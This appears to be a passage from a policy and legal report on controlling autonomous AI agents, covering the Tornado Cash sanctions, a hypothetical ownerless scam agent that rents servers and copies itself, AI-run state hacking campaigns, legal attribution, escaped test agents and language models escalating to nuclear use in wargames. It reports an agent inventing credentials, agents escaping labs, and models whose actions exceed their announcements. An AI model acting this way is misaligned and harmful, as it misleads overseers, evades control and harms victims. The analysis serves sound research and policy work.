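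American prosecutors charged Semenov, who remains at large, and Roman Storm, who was arrested in Washington state in 2023. Their case against Storm focused on what the developers still ran after 2020, such as the website most people used to reach the pools. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Storm has asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and prosecutors have asked to retry him on the other two charges.

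Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that prosecutors would generally not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose makers never hold users' money. An American who writes a new mixer may therefore be safer than Storm was, at least while that policy lasts. The Dutch reasoning is harsher and would work better for cases involving AI agents. Under it, someone who deliberately releases a program that nobody can stop can't use their inability to stop it as a defence.

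Mixers with an operator are much easier to prosecute. A court sentenced Roman Sterlingov to twelve and a half years for running Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer, and a federal appeals court has upheld the conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

### What happened to use of the service

The pools worked exactly as before on 9 August 2022, but far fewer people used them. Brownworth and colleagues compared activity on Ethereum before the sanctions with activity up to December 2023. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) covers the first eight weeks of sanctions, and *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) covers three blockchains until June 2025.

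| Study | Measure | Change after the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* | Daily deposits, first eight weeks | Down about 83% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Weekly deposits, to December 2023 | From 1,184 to 307, down 74% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Weekly withdrawals, to December 2023 | From 1,093 to 341, down 69% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions, first month | Down more than 90% on each blockchain |

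The New York figures are the most reliable. Cristodaro and colleagues write that Tornado Cash averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions, but they count only about 202,000 deposits there in total up to June 2025. Even if all of them had come before August 2022, the average would be under 1,500 a week. The 3,800 figure looks more like a busy week than a normal one, which would exaggerate the fall after the sanctions.

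The studies also differ on how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that after a wave of withdrawals, every Ethereum pool except the largest eventually held more than before, while Cristodaro and colleagues found that Ethereum's pools together lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months. The findings may differ partly because most of the money was in the largest pool. Cristodaro and colleagues also found no rebound in use after the delisting, though they had only three months of data from that period.

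Companies and individuals around the pools did the government's work by making the pools harder to use. The main websites went down, some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments linked to Tornado Cash, and popular wallet programs showed warnings or cut off access. Ethermine, the mining group that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped processing them. As cautious users left, those who remained had a smaller crowd to hide in, which gave them another reason to leave.

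Cooperation weakened with distance from the user. The next operators along the chain are "builders", who choose which transactions go into each new block of the ledger. Twelve of them assembled about 79% of the blocks that Brownworth and colleagues examined. Several large builders began excluding Tornado Cash transactions after the Treasury won in the trial court in 2023, and from then on two builders produced over half of the blocks that included them. Pressure on those two might have slowed the service considerably. But a transaction needs only one willing builder, and the share of blocks carrying Tornado Cash transactions grew over the period. Those blocks did not pay better than others, so the researchers concluded that the builders who kept including the transactions did so on principle.

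None of these counts separates criminals from other users, and Cristodaro and colleagues could not see how many users had moved to other services. Presumably the Treasury was least worried about the people most likely to obey a sanction. In November 2023 the FBI and European police seized Sinbad, a mixer that had operators and servers and that North Korean hackers had been using. By the following March the Lazarus Group was sending money through Tornado Cash again, according to the blockchain analysis company Elliptic. The sanctions had greatly reduced use of the service but had not kept out the customers who prompted them.

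### An agent without an owner

Suppose a man in Leeds sets up an AI agent that runs an online investment scam. He gives it a cryptocurrency wallet, tells it to pay its own costs, and dies. The agent keeps renting computers, writing to victims and collecting their money. Nobody else knows it exists. Rajagopalan found that no liability doctrine works without an identifiable developer or deployer. That would apply here, because the man is dead and the company that trained the model may be impossible to identify from the scam's messages.

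An AI agent could plausibly have money. In 2024 an AI account called Truth Terminal received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its wallet was soon worth more than $1 million, but its well-known human creator managed the account. It would be much harder for an agent to support itself for years without a person managing it, because it would have to find customers or victims, repair its own faults and replace every supplier that dropped it.

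In one way the Leeds agent is more exposed than Tornado Cash. A capable language model is far too big to run on a blockchain, so the agent has to rent ordinary computers from their owners. *Van Loon* would not protect it, because the servers belong to a hosting company and the ether in the wallet belongs to the dead man's estate or to the victims. American prosecutors can also sue the property itself in a civil forfeiture case, which does not require a living defendant.

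**Seizing the servers.** If the agent runs on one machine in Britain, police can take it with a warrant, and the disk may contain the key to the wallet. This won't stop the agent if a copy exists elsewhere. In January 2021, police in eight countries jointly seized the servers behind Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers. People rebuilt it within ten months, and an agent might rebuild itself from a surviving copy. Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, which could not react to sanctions, an agent that loses a server can rent another under a different name. To seize machines abroad, police would have to request legal assistance, which is slow. Australia avoided this in the Medicare case because OpenAI cooperated.

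Police could shrink the population without catching every copy at once, though. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each copy earns enough to start a new one every ten days. If the average copy lasts eight days before somebody shuts it down, it leaves 0.8 successors, and the population shrinks. If it lasts twenty days, it leaves two, and the population doubles with each generation. A hosting company that answers complaints within a week would therefore do more good than a treaty request that takes ten months.

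A bank would freeze the dead man's account as soon as it heard of his death. Some digital currencies also have an issuer who can freeze them. In August 2022 Circle, which issues a dollar-backed coin, froze about $75,000 of it in Tornado Cash addresses. Ether has no issuer, and a court order cannot move it without the wallet's key. Police would have to wait until the agent tried to exchange its ether for ordinary money, which it may never need to do if it finds suppliers who accept ether.

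Exchanges also have rights. Brooke Law Group (2026), which represented the exchange Kyrrex, reports that in *Jones v Persons Unknown* the Court of Appeal in London set aside a judgment that had taken 98.2 bitcoin from Kyrrex, because Kyrrex had never been a party to the case. Victims can still recover money through an exchange, but they have to sue it properly, which takes time.

**Pressing the suppliers** looks like the best approach because a company can drop a customer without a conviction, which is also why it worked on Tornado Cash's websites. If the agent depends on a commercial model that it reaches over the internet, the AI company can close the account and stop every copy that uses it. If the agent has its own downloaded model, there is no such account to close, and police would have to go to its hosting companies instead.

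Those companies often cannot tell that a customer is a program. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities, but a stolen passport might get past that check, and some hosts elsewhere advertise that they ignore complaints. The builders who kept processing Tornado Cash transactions are a discouraging precedent, because an agent needs only one host that will take its money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that businesses deal only with registered agents, but that would also depend on businesses cooperating.

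An agent that steals its computing power pays no rent and doesn't depend on a hosting company. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices, with no central point for shutting them off. The intermediaries would then be the makers of television boxes, internet providers, and thousands of device owners unaware that anything is wrong.

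Police have some experience removing malicious software from other people's devices. In December 2023 the FBI obtained court orders to delete malware that Chinese state hackers had placed on hundreds of American home and office routers, and it deleted the malware without first asking the owners. The warrants covered only devices in the United States. The FBI also knew exactly which program it was deleting, while an AI agent could change its methods from one device to the next.

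## An espionage campaign run with an AI agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI agent for writing software. It concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using the agent to break into other organisations' computers. Unlike an ownerless agent, which leaves police with nobody to charge, this one had operators who wanted the break-ins to happen. But they were probably in a country that would not hand them over.

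Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a handful of them.

The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the riskier steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per hacking campaign. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours looking for a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day after publication.

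Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the same work would have taken about ten people. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he said that people built the system around the model, and that this was the hardest part. The 80–90% figure apparently leaves that work out. The agent also claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

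Anthropic has said little about how it caught the group, except that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It publicly disclosed the campaign on 13 November. The next day Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the findings but objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). He added that China opposed hacking.

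### What outsiders could check

When security companies disclose an attack like this one, they usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attacking machines, so that other organisations can look for them in their own records. Anthropic published none. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that other organisations therefore could not tell whether they too were victims. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, rated the disclosure "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but noted that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene.

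Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. He also gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seems to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence he could not disclose.

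Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American product whose maker was likely to notice them. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the job and the hackers did not expect to be caught.

It is easy to believe that somebody ran this campaign, because Anthropic was admitting that hackers had got round its safeguards. The claim about China is harder for outsiders to assess, because anyone who wanted to frame China could also have worked Chinese office hours.

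### Campaigns disclosed in 2026

State hackers' use of agents has since become common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation and a group of Chinese speakers probably working from Changsha. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports on spying by a group called Silent Lynx, which the security firm CloudSEK uncovered through a server the hackers had left exposed. The most serious case may be the one reported in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), though officials have not made clear how much damage the breaches did.

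| Targets | Suspected culprit | Link to a government |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | A Russian-speaking operator | Consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group |
| About 50 organisations worldwide | Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates | Some of their collecting matched state intelligence priorities |
| Tajikistan's railways and government documents | Silent Lynx, tied to Kazakhstan with medium confidence | None established |
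| Systems used by the CIA and FBI, and the US Agriculture Department | Hackers tied to China | US officials think it likely |

The intruders in the American case used Artex, a hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 for defensive work. Artex has no AI model of its own and can use almost any. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have misused it. Greig's *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026) reports that the users include Chinese and North Korean state groups as well as ordinary criminals.

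### Three layers of attribution

When one state suspects another of an intrusion, attribution has three layers. The technical layer is identifying the machines, accounts and people that carried it out. The legal layer is determining whether international law treats those people's conduct as the act of a state. The political layer is deciding whether to accuse the other state, and here ministers also consider trade, alliances and the risk of exposing their own spies.

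Investigators can finish the technical work without a government taking either of the other steps. Over several weeks, American officials grew more confident that hackers tied to China had used Artex against the CIA. On 4 December 2026 *The New York Times* published what they had told its reporters, so their suspicion became public without a formal accusation from the government. The White House and the FBI did not immediately comment, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

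Governments tend to be slow to make formal accusations. Russia disabled thousands of Viasat satellite modems an hour before it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the European Union, Britain and the United States publicly blamed it 75 days later. That was fast compared with the almost eight months Britain and the United States took to blame Russia for NotPetya, a destructive worm of 2017.

A company can do the technical work and its opinion may influence the other layers, but it can't decide them. Anthropic's description of the campaign as "state-sponsored" is an intelligence judgement, and the term has no fixed legal meaning. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends separate findings on whose system carried out an operation, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, because proving one does not prove the others.

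### Article 8 and effective control

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Courts treat many of the articles as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. Under Article 4, the acts of a state's organs, including its army and intelligence services, count as acts of the state. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their orders.

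Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as the state's if that person is in fact acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state in carrying out that conduct.

The International Court of Justice had already set a high standard for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped choose their targets. The court held that the contras' abuses were not acts of the United States, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised groups, but in 2007 the International Court rejected that test for state responsibility and required control over each operation.

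Suppose a government hires a private hacking firm to find out whatever it can about a neighbour's drone industry. The firm passes this goal to an agent and lets it choose its own targets. The agent breaks into a hospital because an engineer from a drone company is a patient there.

Article 8 refers to persons, so a court would examine the conduct of the firm's staff and treat the agent as their tool. The neighbour would probably fail to prove control, because nobody in the government knew about the hospital, and in *Nicaragua* even helping to choose targets was not enough. The neighbour has a better argument that the firm acted on instructions, since the government ordered the collection of information about drones and the agent entered the hospital to get some. The firm would answer that nobody asked for hospital records. The Commission's commentary excludes conduct that was only incidentally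 connected with an operation and escaped the state's control, so a court could accept either argument.

If intelligence officers had run the agent themselves, Article 4 would apply and the neighbour would not need to prove control over the particular break-in. A government that wants to avoid responsibility therefore has a reason to hire outsiders and give them vague goals. A court could reduce that incentive by treating every break-in as part of a single operation that began when the agent was launched, at least where the government knew that the agent would choose its own targets. This seems the better reading because, although the contras' commanders made their own decisions, a government that orders the use of such an agent has accepted whatever targets the agent picks.

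Saito and Godsoe (2026) discuss a similar difficulty in the law of war in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack, but if the civilian launches an agent and walks away, the agent's later decisions cause the harm. Saito and Godsoe argue that much depends on how specific the agent's goal was, for which they define five levels, and that existing technical tools for governing AI do not record this. Such a record would also be valuable evidence under Article 8.

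In the 2025 campaign the operators chose the targets and approved the attacks, so they clearly controlled the agent. Unless the operators were themselves state officials, Article 8 would require separate proof of their link to Beijing, such as orders or payments. Such a link can be hard to establish, as in the Changsha case, where one of the two students had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another. The group gathered foreign military documents, which would interest Chinese intelligence, but it concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. The group could have been a state contractor or ambitious students building a portfolio.

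*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that there is a structural gap in accountability, because the rules for online platforms don't cover states and humanitarian law assumes human operators. The gap is narrower under the law of state responsibility, which makes a state responsible for what its own officers do, whatever tools they use.

Even if the victim proves that another state was behind the intrusion, it may have no legal claim, because international law does not clearly forbid spying in peacetime. The victim would also have to show that the intrusion broke a rule, for example by damaging systems or interfering with government functions. If it cannot prove that the other state was behind the intrusion, it could still argue that the state failed in its duty of due diligence, but it would face the same difficulties that Australia would have faced over Medicare.

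### Punishment and denial

Governments can deter an attack by threatening to punish the attacker or by making the attack unlikely to succeed, which is called denial. Punishments for hacking have included sanctions, criminal charges against named officers, the expulsion of diplomats and retaliation in kind. Denial comes mostly from routine security work, such as repairing known flaws and keeping backups.

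To include denial, the simple inequality for crime needs two more terms. An attack on one target pays if

s × V > c + p × F

where s is the chance of success, V the value of what the attacker would get, c the cost of trying, p the probability of punishment and F the penalty. The table uses invented numbers, with V at 100.

| Attacker | Expected gain (s × V) | Cost and expected penalty (c + p × F) | Does the attack pay? |
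|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 10% × 100 = 10 | 8 + 3 = 11 | No |
| Agent | 10% × 100 = 10 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Yes |
| Agent, expected penalty tripled | 10% × 100 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 | Break-even |
| Agent, better defences | 4% × 100 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Break-even |

Deterrence fails in the second row only because attacking has become cheaper. To restore it, the victim must triple the expected penalty or cut the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 4%.

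The threat of punishment has sometimes worked against state hackers. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets. In September 2015, under threat of American sanctions, Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that China would not steal secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply since mid-2014, though it also credited changes inside China. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, which governments expect to continue.

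Defenders can use denial without knowing who is attacking, because a repaired flaw stops a spy, a thief and a runaway test equally well. Denial should work against Artex, which typically tries known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed. It may work less well against a patient state. The Russian group had agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. According to Anthropic, this puts the burden of each new defence back on the defenders, at least in theory.

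### What agents do to the evidence

Deterrence by punishment depends on p, and agents could lower it by making attackers harder to identify. Klein could use office hours and holidays as evidence because people had to be present to direct the work. An agent that needs no approvals can work through nights and holidays. Skill also used to help identify attackers, because only a few governments could manage a complex operation against many victims. Anthropic's investigators now say that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. The tools used are also weaker evidence, because Salt Typhoon and a gang of bank robbers may both be using Artex.

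Attacks run by AI agents can still leave many traces. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports Google's view that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave a noisy trail. Artex does not hide its activity by default, and its bursts of rapid requests are easy to recognise. These bursts show that an agent was used, but they give much less evidence of who sent it. Investigators still benefit from human carelessness, such as the server that Silent Lynx left exposed.

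Hackers could lay false trails before AI agents existed. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features copied from North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Forging such features took expertise, and an agent could presumably try many imitations with little effort. Stolen credentials for AI models create another kind of false trail, because the model's provider sees the activity under the rightful owner's name. Anthropic found that one French-speaking hacktivist had run a campaign for a month entirely on stolen credentials.

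A government that is caught can now also say that the intrusion was an accident. Before July 2026, few people would have believed that a laboratory's agent had broken into a foreign ministry's systems by mistake. The excuse is believable after the Hugging Face break-in, whose source was unknown for days, and similar admissions from Anthropic, Meta and Google. It can also be partly checked, because a real test leaves instructions, logs and staff messages from before the intrusion. A government that claims an accident but refuses to show any of these should expect little sympathy.

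An accident would not always be a legal defence. The articles on state responsibility contain no general requirement of intent. If a state laboratory's agent shut down a foreign power station, the state might be responsible even if nobody at the laboratory meant it to happen, depending on which rule the state had broken.

### Provider logs

The best argument that agents could make attribution easier is that most capable models run on their providers' computers. Investigators usually start with the victim's machines and work backwards through servers the attacker rented or hijacked. The provider has records of the attacker's side of the campaign, including the instructions, the approvals and the targets where the attack failed. Anthropic could list about 30 targets from its own records, while each victim could have seen only the intrusion on its own network. Anthropic's investigators also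 traced two of the Changsha operators to a university and a course of study.

These logs could also help with the legal layer. An instruction to collect documents about a foreign army's drones is much better evidence of purpose than a fragment of malware. If the group ran the agent during a test, the instructions should show that too.

However, a provider sees only the use of its own models, and a group can divide its work between several providers. Stolen credentials can make an innocent customer look responsible. Providers also choose what to release, and a government accused on the word of an American company will say, as Lin did, that there is no evidence. A provider could partly answer that objection by letting investigators from a neutral country inspect its logs.

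Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the more serious limit. If a group runs such a model on its own machines, no provider has a record of the campaign. Silent Lynx used Hermes, an open-source agent, mainly with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models for download. CloudSEK could describe how the operator used the agent only because the records were on the exposed server. If the group had instead paid DeepSeek to run the models, logs might exist in China, where a foreign investigator would have trouble getting them.

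Investigators using provider logs will therefore probably identify careless or hurried attackers more often than well-prepared ones. The logs are still useful, because even the well-funded, skilled group behind the 2025 campaign used Claude. But each public disclosure gives the next group another reason to run its own model instead.

### Six hours to decide

Suppose an intruder enters the network of a European country's electricity operator at 1am and has administrator control by 3.30am. That speed is realistic, since the FBI says some intrusions reach privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The requests come from a server rented in a rival state, in bursts too fast for a person to send. The intruder is copying plans of the grid and ignoring customers' bank details. Ministers meet at 7am, and some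 of them want to expel the rival's diplomats.

The operator's security staff start from past cases, and estimate a 50% chance of espionage, 40% of crime and 10% of an escaped test. They think a spy would behave like this 60% of the time, a criminal 10% and an escaped agent 30%. To update the estimates, they multiply each starting figure by the matching likelihood and divide by the total:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.37

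Espionage accounts for 0.30 of that 0.37, or 81%. The rented server hardly matters, because anybody could have rented it.

They also ask the large AI companies to search their logs. They assume a company would find a matching test within hours in half of all real escapes. They allow a 1% chance of a false match when there was no escape, for example because a spy had stolen a laboratory's credentials.

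| Estimate (invented figures, rounded) | Espionage | Crime | Escaped test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After seeing which files the intruder copies | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| If a company finds a matching test | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| If no company finds one | 84% | 11% | 4% |

A match would reverse the conclusion, but the lack of one changes little because the companies may not have finished searching. A laboratory also may not search if it hasn't noticed that its agent is missing, and OpenAI did not notice for days that its own was.

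With no match at 7am, the ministers would be wrong about one time in six if they treated the intrusion as espionage, and they still would not know which state was spying. They can wait until they know more before expelling diplomats. Meanwhile, they need to disconnect the control systems from the network, replace passwords and copy the logs immediately, which is sensible whoever the intruder is.

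The intelligence service may object, because it would often rather watch a spy than lock one out. Watching is dangerous here because an agent with administrator control of a power grid could cause a blackout while pursuing some other goal, and the people watching might have only minutes to stop it. The government should also telephone the rival state before accusing it of anything, and ask it to have the server shut down and its records preserved. If the rival replies that one of its laboratories has lost control of an agent, ministers can ask for the test's logs that morning, when there has been little time to fabricate them.

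## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders in a nuclear crisis may have much less time than the ministers in the electricity example, who could wait until morning before accusing anyone. American and Chinese specialists warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Leaders in that position depend on advisers, some of whom now use language models. Since 2024, researchers have tested how such models handle a crisis by having them play the leaders.

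### Schelling on threats

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of nuclear threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). A threat to destroy another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. Schelling's solution was a threat "that leaves something to chance". A government that would never start a nuclear war on purpose can still raise the risk of one, for example by sending troops into a disputed area. The two sides then compete in their willingness to bear this shared risk.

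Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a disputed territory at 50 and puts the cost of nuclear war at 1,000. If it backs down, it loses 50. If it stands firm, it keeps the territory unless war breaks out. It should therefore stand firm only while

r × 1,000 < 50

where r is the risk of war. That means backing down once the risk passes 5%. A government that put the cost of war at only 100 would hold out until the risk reached 50%. Deterrence therefore needs decision-makers who dread the war they are risking.

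Each side must also be able to read the other's signals. Schelling's example was the American garrison in West Berlin, which was far too small to stop the Soviet army. It was there to ensure that an attack would kill Americans, after which the United States could hardly stay out. Moscow could believe that threat more easily than one made only in a speech.

Finally, leaders need time to reconsider. Schelling described how two governments that both want peace might still fight because each fears the other is about to strike first. This fear is worse when forces can act within minutes. Automated military systems could also react to each other, as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash.

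### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first experiments. In each simulation, copies of a single model played eight fictional nations over 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions that ran from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback was the most erratic.

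In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 200 national security experts in a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that the models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. All the models in both experiments are now obsolete.

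### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model faced each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions formed a 30-step escalation ladder, an idea Payne took from the strategist Herman Kahn. The ladder ran from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each step had a score, from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions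 of the steps. Tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike on a military target, scored 450.

At least one side reached that level in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. The table shows win rates against other models and the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each nuclear level.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
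|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 29% | 7% |

Eight steps on the ladder were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model took any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action the models chose was returning forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Threats also rarely worked, as opponents de-escalated only 18% of the time after an action at the tactical level or above.

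GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six games without a deadline, where it lost to every rival, but reached that level of escalation in all eight games with one. In one of those eight, against Gemini, it mostly held back for 18 turns. On turn 19 of 20, just after Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

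A model's announcements were a poor guide to what it would do in a serious crisis. When Claude chose a low step on the escalation ladder, its action roughly matched its announcement 84% of the time. When it chose a step in the middle, around the first nuclear levels, it went further than announced 70% of the time. An opponent who had learned to trust Claude's announcements early on would often have underestimated how far it would go at those levels.

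### Did the rules cause the escalation?

Payne's game included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the computer would escalate it by one to three steps, and only that model would know the escalation was unintended. Two of the three all-out attacks happened this way, both from GPT-5.2, which never chose an all-out attack itself. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and objects that Payne's totals include them with the models' deliberate choices.

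Payne does say that both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks were accidents, but the objection is fair. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat into a tactical strike, so the number of games with deliberate nuclear use may be below 20. The count also includes everything that scored 450 or more, and two of the steps above 450 are threats against cities, not strikes. This probably makes little difference, because Payne reports only three such threats before anyone had used a weapon. Neither problem affects the finding about concessions, because accidents happened only at nuclear levels and could not have hidden a concession.

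More seriously, the game left little room for retaliation. The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two steps, and a large enough lead ended the game at once. A player could therefore win with a nuclear attack before the victim had another turn. The rules treated an exchange as mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out attacks in the same turn. In Schelling's terms, nuclear war was hardly worse for a losing player than losing, so that player had little reason to hold back.

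The models could not see the scoring, but some of their instructions encouraged the same behavior that it rewarded. In one scenario, the instructions said that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In another, they said that defeat would mean the destruction of the regime and that "all options must be considered". These two scenarios also had deadlines, and Payne accepts that the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the rest of the story. A known last turn is also artificial, because nobody can respond to a move made on it, whereas real governments have to deal with the consequences of what they do.

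In response to the charge that the Cold War setting primed the models, Payne argues that some historical background is useful, that each model played both sides, and that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. If the setting had determined the result, they should have behaved alike. The differences in behaviour are good evidence that the models differ, but they don't show how much the models would escalate under calmer instructions, since a dramatic prompt could make all three escalate more, by different amounts.

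Payne also offers two explanations for the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Or the human taboo against using these weapons may be weaker than it looks, because it has been tested for only about 80 years. No humans played in the tournament, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

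### Calmer games

League and Dawson (2026), researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected to see the escalation that Payne had reported. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describes a game in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a border dispute, and the AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, the researchers instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

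League and Dawson suggest that the goals set in a game may cause escalation more than the character of the models does. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had blamed the training text, because strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Both explanations could be right. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Still, the main change they made before their third version was to Red's goal, so goals probably matter a good deal. That is only partly reassuring, because an officer who asks a model for advice will usually give it an objective.

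Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of running a long game. Eight models answered 76 multiple-choice scenarios about escalation, five times for each version of the wording. The rate at which models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Actual use was much rarer. Gemini chose it most often, in 1.9% of answers, but was also the model most likely to choose no escalation.

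The gap between 1.9% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because one figure counts answers and the other counts games. Payne's games had about 31 choices each. If a player chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time, and each choice were independent of the others, then

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 45%

of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the instructions and the way each side's moves provoked the other's.

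The models' inconsistency may be the more worrying result for anyone who wants to use one as an adviser. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. An officer who asks once will see one confident answer and may never learn that asking again would have produced a different one. The advice also varied by country. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, though the benchmark can't show whether that was bad advice.

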